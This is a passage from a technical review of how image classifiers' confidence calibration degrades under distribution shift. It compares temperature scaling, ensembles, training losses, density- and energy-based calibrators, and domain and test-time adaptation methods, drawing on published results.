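Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error under corruption, but it removed a smaller share where the error was larger, about 61% at the CIFAR-10 median and 38% at the 75th percentile. We would expect this if the temperature reduced overconfidence but was too low to remove it. Temperature scaling helped less on ImageNet, where the median Brier score fell only from 0.733 to 0.726.

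Ensembles did better at every point in the table. Averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence most on images where the networks disagree, whereas temperature scaling divides the logits for every image by the same number. The ensembles' larger size does not seem to explain their advantage, since single CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Even so, every method in the study became less well calibrated as the shift increased, and good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to corrupted ones.

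### Architecture and pretraining

Both networks are convolutional designs from the mid-2010s, so the result might have been specific to them. Minderer and colleagues assembled 180 networks from 16 families and added natural shifts to the synthetic ones: ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by the original procedure; ImageNet-R, drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes; and ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a 50-layer residual network misclassified them. The slower decline in calibration already noted for networks without convolutions (here vision transformers and MLP-Mixers) remained on the corrupted photographs after temperature scaling.

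Minderer and colleagues found that, within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean ImageNet photographs but better calibrated under strong corruption. The families that were best calibrated on clean photographs also tended to be best calibrated on the natural shifts. Ovadia and colleagues reported a seemingly contradictory result, but they varied the calibration method and kept the network design fixed, whereas Minderer and colleagues varied the design.

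The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences in calibration between model families. BiT, a family of residual networks, had almost the same ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for the smallest version). Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture probably matters a great deal. However, they inferred this mostly by elimination, and the families also differ in their training recipes.

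Roschewitz and colleagues have since found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) are much better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and they attribute this to pretraining rather than model size. This is compatible with the BiT finding, because the BiT comparison varied the amount of pretraining and measured its effect on clean photographs.

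### Networks that start out underconfident

By the same arithmetic as in the temperature table, a network can be underconfident on an easier domain. With $T = 2.89$, fitted at 80% accuracy, it would be 15 points underconfident if it were 95% accurate on the new domain and its logits had not changed. New domains are seldom that much easier, though, and the best-documented cases of underconfidence result from how the network was trained.

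Label smoothing, a common training technique, can make a classifier underconfident. With ten classes, a typical setting uses target probabilities of 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each other class. The loss is then lowest when the true logit exceeds the others by about 4.5, and a larger gap increases it. A network that learns these targets and is right on 97% of new images will be underconfident by about 6 percentage points.

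A network that is underconfident on clean images can appear to become better calibrated as conditions get worse. Minderer and colleagues saw this in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study whose developers had used label smoothing. It was strongly underconfident on clean photographs, and its ECE fell as corruption increased because the usual drift towards overconfidence cancelled this initial bias. Once they corrected the bias with a temperature fitted on clean images, its ECE rose with corruption, as it did for the other families. They also trained one network design with several amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE at every severity, though the best amount varied with severity. After scaling, training without smoothing gave the lowest ECE at every severity.

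Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a residual network, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer). The newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. For example, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The newer networks' ECE fell further as corruption increased on ImageNet-C.

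Hekler and colleagues describe this as improved robustness and attribute it partly to the cancelling of underconfidence. Temperature scaling gives a network that is underconfident on source images a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on every domain, including those where it was already about right. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, so a developer who saw only source data would have good reason to apply it. But it increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5.

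Cancelling is probably not the full explanation, since the newer networks' confidence also rose less relative to their accuracy, and after correction they still had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. But the advantage disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. ECE rose along with the error rate, as it does in older networks. They take this as a sign that the ImageNet result comes from extensive pretraining on similar pictures and not from the networks' designs. They did not separate the possible causes, and six networks are too few to do so.

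### CLIP and its built-in temperature

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learnt from images paired with text and can classify without any labelled source images. It converts the image and a phrase naming each class into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the image's list is to each phrase's. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) explains that CLIP divides each similarity by 0.01, a value learnt in pretraining, and then applies the softmax. With two classes and similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the confidence is 99% with the division and 51% without it. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the probabilities of CLIP-type models as nearly uniform, but it is referring to raw similarities.

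With its own divisor, CLIP is fairly well calibrated on several hard shifts. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) gives these results for one version of CLIP without adaptation:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 8.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 3.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 4.9% |

CLIP misclassifies more than half of the sketches, yet its ECE on them is below 5%. It never trained on ImageNet's labels, so it could not overfit to them, and "source" and "target" do not have their usual meaning for it. Its pretraining data may well have included sketches.

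Results vary more across other subjects. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4% on ten more specialised datasets, ranging from 1.6% on Caltech's everyday objects to 9.1% on EuroSAT's satellite images. CLIP can also be underconfident. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found that dividing CLIP's logits by a further temperature of about 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities, improved its ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A single temperature cannot suit both a dataset that needs sharper probabilities and one that needs softer ones, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* notes that a temperature tuned on labelled source data often fails to transfer.

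### One temperature for many domains

Fitting the temperature on a mixture of many domains may not solve the problem, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when the images are pooled. This happened with the wildlife classifier, which was calibrated on daylight and night photographs together but not on either set alone.

In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) treated the clean ImageNet photographs and each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C as separate domains. They fitted one temperature for a 50-layer residual network on all 76 domains together. The network's confidence then matched its accuracy well on the pooled images, but often did not on individual domains, for example under the most severe Gaussian corruption.

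They then fitted the temperature on clean photographs and the mildest and most severe corruptions, and averaged the ECE over those domains on held-out images. The average fell from 7.4% to 5.8% for the residual network and from 4.8% to 4.3% for a vision transformer, but stayed at about 7% for a BiT network. Sampling noise may account for around two points of each figure, since they used 100 bins, but it affects the values before and after scaling about equally.

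Fitting a single temperature to pooled data helped much more on RxRx1, a WILDS dataset of microscope images of cells, where the residual network's average ECE fell from 26.2% to 9.8% on the domains used for fitting. On 14 other experimental batches, it was still 13.8% after scaling. A single temperature can remove the overconfidence that all the domains share, but not the differences between them. When Yu and colleagues instead fitted a separate temperature on labelled images from each domain, confidence was calibrated on all of them.

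## Improving source-only calibration without target images

Labelled target images would be enough to choose the temperature, but developers who don't know where a classifier will be used have no target images, labelled or unlabelled. Researchers have tried fitting the correction on noisy copies of the source images, labelled images from other domains, or images unrelated to the task. They have also changed training to make networks less confident. In each case, the developer's choice of data or settings amounts to a guess about how far accuracy will fall on the target domain.

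### Noisy copies of the source images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, fit the temperature on noisy versions of the held-out source images. They add Gaussian noise to every pixel at ten strengths, chosen so that the network's accuracy falls in equal steps from its usual level to chance. They then pool the ten sets, keeping the original labels, and fit the temperature as usual. Because the steps are equal, accuracy on the pool is halfway between normal accuracy and chance. For a network that classifies 75% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, that is about 38%, so the method in effect assumes that the network will misclassify most images.

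The method works well on CIFAR-10 images that Tomani and colleagues rotated, sheared, shifted or zoomed. Fitting the temperature on noisy images instead of clean ones reduced a 19-layer network's average ECE from 15.8% to 5.3%. But they increased most of these distortions until accuracy was near chance, so the tests suit the method's assumption. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the noisy images gave a better temperature for five of seven networks. They made little difference to a 50-layer residual network's ECE (4.9% against 5.0%) and raised another network's from 4.5% to 9.3%. That last network's ECE was only 5.7% without any correction, so the new temperature probably overshot and left it underconfident.

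A temperature fitted on noisy images left ECE on clean images about as high as it was without correction. Isotonic regression mostly avoided this problem. It replaces the single temperature with a rising step function from old confidence to new, so it can lower the moderate confidences that noisy images tend to get and leave the highest ones nearly unchanged. Fitted on noisy images, it reduced the 50-layer network's ECE on corrupted photographs from 13.0% to 3.7%, but NLL rose from 2.81 to 2.93, perhaps because a step function can give the true class a probability close to zero.

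Gaussian noise cannot represent every shift. Tomani and colleagues argue that a complex shift is the sum of many random changes and is therefore approximately Gaussian. That seems doubtful for a change from photographs to sketches, which alters whole outlines and surfaces together. Still, their noisy images improved calibration for every calibrator they tried on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects from odd angles and on unusual backgrounds.

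### Labelled images from other domains

A developer who has labelled images from several domains can let the temperature vary between them. Yu and colleagues fit a separate temperature on each known domain, then use linear regression to predict a domain's temperature from an image's features. The regression gives each new image its own temperature, even when the image's domain is unknown. On the 14 unseen batches of cell images in RxRx1, the residual network's average ECE was 5.3% with this method, against 13.8% with a single shared temperature. More flexible regressions did little better.

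On ImageNet-C the gain was smaller, with calibration error falling from 5.7% to 4.6% for a residual network and from 4.0% to 3.9% for a vision transformer. This test is also easier than it sounds, because the regression was fitted on the mildest and most severe versions of the corruptions and tested on severities 2 to 4 of the same ones. The right temperature therefore probably lies between temperatures used in the fitting. The theory has the same limitation, since it bounds the error on a new domain by the error on the known domains plus a term that grows with the distance between the new domain and the closest mixture of known ones. The method is a good candidate for a new hospital whose scans look like a blend of other hospitals' scans, but it may not suit a new kind of scanner.

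Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, tested larger changes of style. On Office-Home, they trained a network on one domain, fitted a shared temperature on two others and tested on the fourth. They also grouped the calibration images by features, fitted a temperature for each group and gave each test image its nearest group's temperature. On DomainNet, they trained on two domains and calibrated on three. The table gives average ECE.

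| Temperature fitted on | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uncorrected) | 8.7% | 17.0% |
| Source images | 10.5% | 16.9% |
| Other domains, shared | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Other domains, by group | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Labelled target images (oracle) | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Fitting the correction on source images made calibration on Office-Home worse than no correction. Fitting it on the other domains improved calibration considerably on average, but not for every target. When the target was ordinary photographs, the shared temperature raised ECE from 4.9% to 7.5% on Office-Home and from 11.8% to 13.4% on DomainNet. The temperature was probably too high for photographs because they were easier for the network to classify than the clipart and paintings used for fitting. Gong and colleagues found the lowest errors for domains in the middle of the range from drawings to photographs, which have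 similar domains on either side.

They also report an ECE 8.9 points lower than TransCal's on Office-Home. That comparison is weak because they took TransCal's scores from published results for adapted models, but used source-trained networks for their own. A practical objection to the whole approach is that someone with labelled images from several domains could also train on them, which might raise accuracy on the new domain as well as correct the confidence.

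### Distance from the training images

Density-aware calibration needs only source images. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, measure what the last layer ignores, the distance from an image's features to those of the training images. They do so at several layers of the network and use the results to set each image's temperature:

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0$$

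Here $s_l(x)$ is the distance at layer $l$ from image $x$ to its $k$-th nearest training image, with $k$ between 10 and 200 depending on the dataset. The fitted weights minimise the squared error of the probabilities on held-out source images. The weights cannot be negative, so a more distant image never gets a lower temperature. Developers can then apply temperature scaling or another calibrator to the result.

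Adding the distances to temperature scaling reduced ECE, averaged over clean and corrupted ImageNet photographs, from 6.6% to 4.8% for a 169-layer network and from 7.2% to 4.4% for a BiT network. For a vision transformer, ECE fell from 4.2% to 3.8%, the same as with no correction. Brier scores improved less, from 0.651 to 0.646 for the 169-layer network, and ECE on clean photographs hardly changed. The fitting put weight on a few earlier layers and never on the logits, which are all that ordinary temperature scaling uses.

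The method learns from source images alone how quickly errors increase with distance, so it must extrapolate to images much further away. It also misses any shift that doesn't move images further from the training data. If boar become nine times as common as deer, a blurred shape is no further from the training photographs than before, but the probability that it is a boar has changed. The same problem arises when a clinic grades familiar-looking retinal photographs by a stricter rule.

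### Unrelated images in the calibration set

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, set each image's temperature from a quantity called the energy, which they compute from the logits:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 have an energy of −3.2. Adding 5 to all three lowers the energy to −8.2 but leaves every probability the same. Training tends to lower the energy of images that the network classifies correctly, so a high energy can be a warning sign.

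To use this, Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of correctly classified source images. They fit another, $P_2$, to the energies of misclassified images together with some pictures unrelated to the task. Each new image then gets the temperature

$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(x))$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary source-fitted temperature. They choose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimise squared error on the source images and the unrelated pictures combined. If a shift produces wrong predictions with large logits, like the sketches that landed far on the wrong side of the boundary in the dog and cat example, their energies will look like those of correct predictions and the method won't lower their confidence.

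Roschewitz and colleagues asked how much of the benefit comes from the energy and how much from the unrelated pictures. They added the same pictures, close-up photographs of textures, to the data used to fit $T$ in plain temperature scaling. No class is right for a texture, so they labelled each one with equal probability for every class.

For example, suppose the two-class network whose logits always differ by 4 is 95% accurate on source images and 70% accurate on target images, and that its logits also differ by 4 on the textures. Each texture then counts as a half-right prediction, which pulls the fitted confidence towards 50%.

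| Textures, relative to source images | Fitted T | Confidence | Source ECE | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 95% | 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 1.74 | 91% | 4% | 21% |
| 50% | 2.89 | 80% | 15% | 10% |
| 100% | 4.13 | 72.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |

The textures make the network less confident in general, and the developer controls how much by choosing how many to add. They provide no information about the target domain, so if accuracy does not drop there, the correction worsens calibration on that domain as well.

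### Restraining confidence during training

Developers can also discourage large logits while the network is learning. Label smoothing replaces the true label $y$, a list of zeros and a single one, with $(1-\lambda)y + \lambda/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Entropy regularisation keeps the original labels and subtracts a bonus for spreading the probability out:

$$L = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

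The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Like label smoothing, the entropy bonus gives the loss a minimum at finite logits.

With two classes and the settings that Roschewitz and colleagues used ($\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$), label smoothing discourages high confidence more strongly than entropy regularisation does. The loss on a training image is lowest at 97.5% confidence with label smoothing, about 99.995% with entropy regularisation, and about 96% with both. Focal loss, a third option, multiplies the loss on each image by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, so images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly have little influence on training.

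None of these techniques requires a separate calibration step. But they set the classifier's confidence on training images and don't specify how fast it should fall as images become less like them.

### A comparison on realistic shifts

Most of the evidence for density-aware and energy-based calibration came from corrupted photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues tested both approaches, alongside simpler methods, on eight tasks with more realistic shifts.

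| Task | Classes | Change from source to target |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 (animals) | 17 | Different subtypes of the same classes |
| Entity30 (objects and animals) | 30 | Different subtypes of the same classes |
| Camelyon17 (tissue patches) | 2 | New hospitals and stains |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | New scanners and patients |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | New equipment and countries |
| Mammograms (breast density) | 4 | New scanners |
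| iWildCam | 182 | New camera sites |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs to five other styles |

For each task, the study trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four foundation models (five for medical images), using each of five training losses: ordinary NLL, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, the last two combined, and focal loss. It tested the resulting 420 models with ten post-hoc calibrators, measuring ECE and the Brier score. It included no Bayesian networks or domain adaptation methods, so it compares ways of improving a source-only model but cannot rank that approach against adapted or Bayesian ones.

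Adding texture photographs helped more consistently than any choice of calibrator. For single networks trained from scratch, calibrators fitted with textures had the best ECE and Brier scores under shift on all eight tasks, regardless of training loss. The textures helped even on medical scans, which look nothing like them. ECE differed significantly between calibrators fitted with textures and those fitted without, but not among those fitted with them. Temperature scaling with textures performed at least as well as energy-based calibration, so most of the benefit seems to come from the extra images.

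They used one texture for every ten calibration images. The best proportion varied between tasks, and they chose 10% because it balanced source and target calibration well on most of them. Judging that balance requires labelled target images, which a developer working only with source data would not have. The results may therefore be slightly better than the 10% rule would give on a new task.

Density-aware calibration was less reliable here than on corrupted photographs. It helped substantially on mammograms, changed little on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays, and made some calibrators worse on tissue patches. Corruption may be an unusually favourable test because stronger corruption usually both moves an image further from the training set and makes errors more likely. By contrast, a new stain could move every tissue patch away from the training set without making the tumours harder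 to recognise.

In networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six, before any post-hoc correction. On Living17 and Entity30, it halved ECE compared with ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After post-hoc correction, however, no loss was consistently better than ordinary training. Minderer and colleagues had found much the same for label smoothing. The combined loss is therefore mainly useful to developers who want to skip post-hoc correction.

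Fine-tuned foundation models kept their advantage under shift with every post-hoc calibrator, and they had an advantage on source images too. It was largest in the Brier score, partly because these models were more accurate. Most of the other findings also held for them. Textures still improved their calibration under shift, and the combined loss had the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on six tasks instead of seven.

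### Calibrating ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles by averaging the predictions of three networks drawn at random from those they had trained. Under shift, these ensembles were better calibrated than single networks, whichever calibration strategy was used. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift than fitting one temperature for the whole ensemble, but on source images the reverse was often true.

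Averaging probably explains why calibrating an ensemble's members separately can limit overconfidence under shift better than calibrating the ensemble as a whole. Suppose two networks give a photograph a 90% probability of showing a dog, and a third gives it a 10% probability of showing a dog and 90% of showing a cat. The members' mean confidence is 90%, but the ensemble's confidence is 63%. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the mean of its members' confidences, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If the members are calibrated on source images, the ensemble will therefore tend to be underconfident on those images. Under shift, this underconfidence offsets some of the usual overconfidence. Fitting the temperature after averaging removes the underconfidence and, with it, the offset.

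Textures often made ensembles less well calibrated. They raised ECE under shift for retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue patches, and raised it even more on source images. This fits the same explanation, because members fitted with textures are already less confident than their source accuracy warrants, and averaging lowers their confidence again. The best results in the study came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models with an ordinary temperature for each member.

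### The cost on source images

Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on in-distribution data. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on Living17, Entity30, retinal photographs, tissue patches and chest X-rays, most clearly in calibrators fitted with textures. The combined training loss often had the same effect. Earlier work had found it with temperatures fitted on noisy images.

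A single temperature cannot calibrate both domains when they need different values. In the two-class example, adding 10% textures lowers target ECE by 4 points and raises source ECE by 4. If the logits also shrink on the target, so that they differ by 3 there instead of 4, target ECE falls by 5 points, from 20% to 15%, while source ECE still rises by 4. A method that sets a temperature for each image can do better, but only if its signal (distance, energy or features) distinguishes the shifted images from the source images.

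How much the worse calibration on source images matters depends on where people will use the classifier. Roschewitz and colleagues gave source and target equal weight and found that temperature scaling with textures had the best average calibration on six of the eight tasks for fine-tuned models. A hospital that sees mostly its usual kind of scan would weigh the source more heavily. In the two-class example with shrinking logits, adding the textures lowers the average ECE only if more than about 44% of the images come from the new domain.

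## What domain adaptation does to a classifier's confidence

Domain adaptation can correct some of a classifier's mistakes, whereas temperature scaling changes only its confidence. *ProCal* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an average accuracy on Office-Home of 60.2% for a source-only model and 71.8% for SHOT, an adaptation method from 2020. Calibration does not necessarily improve too. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so adaptation lowers ECE only if it raises accuracy more than mean confidence. This cannot be checked during training without target labels.

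### Aligning features

DANN, which Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, call the first adversarial adaptation method, trains a classifier and a domain discriminator $D$ against each other:

$$\min_{h,W,b}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{source}}(h,W,b) - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(h,D)$$

$L_{\text{source}}$ is the usual NLL on labelled source images, and $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the discriminator's loss in predicting an image's domain from its features $h$. CDAN also gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions, so it can compare source images of dogs with target images that the network classifies as dogs. MDD replaces the discriminator with a second classifier, which is trained to agree with the first on source images and disagree with it on target images, while the features are trained to prevent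 that disagreement.

The last layer computes confidence from the features alone. If alignment made the distribution of target features identical to that of source features, the confidences would have the same distribution too. Mean confidence on the target would then equal mean confidence on the source, regardless of target accuracy.

In the earlier one-feature example of dogs and cats, the network was 84% accurate and about 92% confident on sketches whose class means had moved from +2 and −2 to +1 and −1. Suppose alignment moves the sketches back into two clusters at +2 and −2 but puts a tenth of them in the wrong cluster. Accuracy rises to 88%, but confidence rises to its source level of 97.7%, so ECE grows from about 7.5% to 9.5%. If only a twentieth are in the wrong cluster, accuracy is 93% and ECE falls below 5%. In this example, alignment reduces ECE only if it raises accuracy above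 about 90%.

The CDAN models that Wang and colleagues trained on Office-Home show much the same pattern. On eight tasks, their accuracy ranges from 49% to 76%, but their estimated mean confidence is always between 90% and 95%. The estimate adds each task's ECE to its accuracy, which assumes the models are overconfident throughout.

MCD trains two classifiers on the same features. It first trains both on the source labels, then trains them to disagree on target images, and then adjusts the features to make them agree again. The classifiers can agree at any level of confidence, even on a wrong label. For a photograph of a dog, both might give "dog" a probability of 60%, or both might give "cat" a probability of 99%. But classifiers trained on the same labels tend to disagree near their decision boundaries, so making them agree probably moves target features away from those boundaries and raises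 confidence.

### Rewarding confident and varied predictions

Other methods act on the target predictions directly, most simply by minimising their entropy. With two classes, let $z$ be the dog logit minus the cat logit and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of a dog. Then

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

Gradient descent therefore changes $z$ in proportion to $z\,p(1-p)$, which always has the same sign as $z$. The network becomes more confident in whatever it already predicts, regardless of the true label, which is not in the formula. The change is zero at 50% confidence and largest at about 82%.

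Suppose 100 sketches all have $z = 1$, so the classifier gives each a 73% probability of showing a dog. If 70 show dogs and 30 show cats, ECE is 3%. If entropy minimisation then raises $z$ to 3 for every sketch, the probability rises to 95%. NLL falls from 0.31 to 0.05 for each dog and rises from 1.31 to 3.05 for each cat. Accuracy stays at 70%, but ECE rises to 25%.

This treats the images separately, but in a real network they share weights, which is how entropy minimisation can improve accuracy. If target images form one cluster per class and the decision boundary cuts through the edge of a cluster, the easiest way to make the predictions for the whole cluster confident may be to move the boundary into the gap between clusters, which corrects the mistakes at the edge. If a cluster lies wholly on the wrong side, its images stay misclassified and their predictions become more confident.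 The network can also reduce entropy without correcting any mistakes by enlarging the logits of every image, which is temperature scaling in reverse.

Entropy alone has a trivial solution, which is to assign every image to one class with full confidence. SHOT adds a term that favours variety. With $\hat{p}_k$ for the average probability of class $k$ over the target images, it minimises

$$L_{\text{IM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p_k \log p_k + \sum_k \hat{p}_k \log \hat{p}_k$$

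This loss is lowest when the network predicts every image's class with full confidence and predicts all classes equally often. At the camera-trap site where boar outnumber deer nine to one, a network that reached this minimum would label half the animals deer, so at least 40% of its predictions would be wrong, all with full confidence. SHOT has other training terms that work against this extreme, but under label shift this one pushes predictions toward the wrong class proportions.

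BNM gets both effects by maximising a single quantity, the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the table of predictions for a batch of images. For two images and two classes, dog and cat, the norm is 1 if both predictions are 50/50, about 1.41 if both are 100% dog, and 2 if one is 100% dog and the other 100% cat. BNM too therefore rewards confident predictions whether or not they are right.

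### Training on pseudo-labels

Self-training gives each target image a provisional label, or pseudo-label, and trains the network on it as if it were correct. When a network learns from real labels, its errors on training images limit its confidence. If the pseudo-labels are the network's own predictions, its predictions always match them, so the loss keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%.

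Pseudo-labels can reduce overconfidence somewhat if they don't come from the network's own prediction for the same image. ATDOC takes them from the network's predictions for similar target images. If these labels agree with the network's own predictions on 80% of a group of similar images, NLL for the group is lowest at 80% confidence. Accuracy may still be below 80%, because the network may make the same mistake on neighbouring images.

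SHOT also trains on pseudo-labels, which it gets by clustering the target images. Zheng and colleagues found that more than 42% of these labels were wrong throughout training on Office-Home's art-to-clipart task. A network that fitted all the labels would be nearly 100% confident but less than 58% accurate. SHOT's accuracy on the task was 57.3%.

### Does ECE rise with accuracy?

Wang and colleagues compared a source-only model with several adapted ones on the 12 Office-Home tasks, all with a 50-layer residual network. Both accuracy and ECE increased from the source-only model to MDD, the newest and strongest method. They found the same on four tasks from Office-31 (31 classes of office objects, shown in product pictures and two kinds of photograph) and on the transfer from ImageNet photographs to sketches. They concluded that adaptation makes models more accurate but less well calibrated,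 and developed TransCal for this reason.

The trend is less clear among the adapted models. The average uncalibrated ECE over the 12 Office-Home tasks in their tables is 23.0% for MDD, 27.9% for CDAN and 28.8% for MCD, so the strongest method was the best calibrated of the three. But on VisDA-2017, MDD had a higher ECE than MCD (30.5% against 25.7%).

A better test compares models that have the same accuracy but different training objectives. *PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about another calibrator for adapted models, reports results close to such a comparison. The table gives the values before any calibration.

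| Dataset | ATDOC accuracy | ATDOC ECE | BNM accuracy | BNM ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 68.3% | 11.8% | 68.7% | 26.8% |
| Office-31 | 84.6% | 7.8% | 84.0% | 14.3% |
| VisDA-2017 | 76.0% | 10.4% | 76.2% | 17.1% |
| DomainNet (126 classes) | 60.9% | 8.2% | 61.6% | 24.3% |

BNM and ATDOC are within a point of each other in accuracy on every dataset, but BNM's ECE is 1.6 to 3 times as high. Accuracy cannot explain that difference, so the objective has a large effect on calibration. MCC, a third method that regularises target predictions, did worse than ATDOC on Office-Home in both accuracy (63.7%) and ECE (14.8%).

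Across the four Office-Home target domains, BNM's accuracy ranges from 54% to 79%, but its mean confidence stays between about 94% and 96%. ATDOC's confidence varies with the domain, from about 75% on clipart to about 85% on product pictures. It is still too high on every domain, but it gives some indication of how hard each one is. Fitting one temperature per task with target labels reduces the average ECE to about 2% for both methods, so most of BNM's extra calibration error comes from the size of its logits.

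The training procedure may matter as much as the choice of method. Hu and colleagues report an average ECE of 14.6% for CDAN and 16.9% for MCD, little more than half of what Wang and colleagues found on the same 12 tasks with the same network design. Training length is one possible reason. Hu and colleagues observed overfitting in target NLL when ATDOC adapted from art to clipart, much as happens in ordinary training.

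Wang and colleagues' finding therefore fairly describes the models they trained, but it does not show that adaptation itself causes miscalibration, because adapting a model changes its objective, training schedule and accuracy together. Hu and colleagues' table doesn't settle the matter either, because it has no source-only row to show whether even ATDOC raised or lowered ECE.

Higher accuracy can lower ECE. For each method in Hu and colleagues' Office-Home table, ECE is lowest on the domain with the highest accuracy. ATDOC's ECE is 22.4% on clipart and 6.1% on photographs, and BNM's is 39.9% and 16.7%. Higher accuracy also limits how large ECE can be when a network is uniformly overconfident. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, such a network with 83% accuracy has an ECE of at most 17%. On VisDA-2017, Zheng and colleagues give a per-class average accuracy of 48% for the source-only model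 and 83% for SHOT. If overall accuracies are close to these averages and SHOT is uniformly overconfident, SHOT must have the lower ECE unless the source-only model's mean confidence was below 65%. Adaptation has also lowered ECE in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Adaptation is most likely to increase ECE when it raises accuracy a little and confidence a lot, as it can on a hard target such as clipart.

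### Updating on incoming images

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier while it is in use, on each batch of images it classifies, without labels or source images. Tent, the starting point for most later methods, minimises the entropy of each batch's predictions. As *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) explains, Tent changes only parameters of the batch-normalisation layers. These layers standardise each feature over a batch, then multiply it by a learnt scale and add a learnt shift. Larger scales can enlarge the logits of every image, so entropy can fall without any change in the predicted classes.

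Recent measurements fit this account. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that calibration error tripled after Tent adapted a network to the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The error rose steadily during the updates, although the type of corruption never changed. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) found that Tent also made the network overconfident on corrupted CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet photographs by raising its confidence in predictions that had been uncertain. Adapting with an energy-based objective gradually lowered ECE.

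*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that on ImageNet-C, ECE tends to rise as the adapted model becomes more accurate than the source model. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a different setting. Like ATDOC, the paper's own method is an exception to this common pattern. It refines predictions while preserving a ranking among them, and it kept both error and ECE low.

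Many of Tent's successors change which images the network learns from. EATA skips images with high entropy because their gradients are noisy. SAR also looks for weights at which small changes barely affect the entropy, which helps with small batches and uneven classes. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that images with low entropy can be unreliable too, and that DeYO was designed to remove the unreliable ones. A filter based on entropy alone excludes uncertain images but keeps confident mistakes, which damage calibration most.

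MEMO makes several altered copies of each image and minimises the entropy of the network's average prediction across them, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). If the network gives one copy 95% for dog and another 95% for cat, the average is 50/50 and its entropy is high, so MEMO penalises confident predictions that conflict. But if the network gives every copy the same wrong answer, it still becomes more confident in that answer.

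*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* traces the extra calibration error to particular predictions. It examines CLIP after adaptation with TPT and TDA, and resets the entropy of some predictions to its value before adaptation.

| Predictions reset | ECE with TPT | ECE with TDA |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that became less certain | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| All | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Only those that became more certain | 5.2% | 4.9% |

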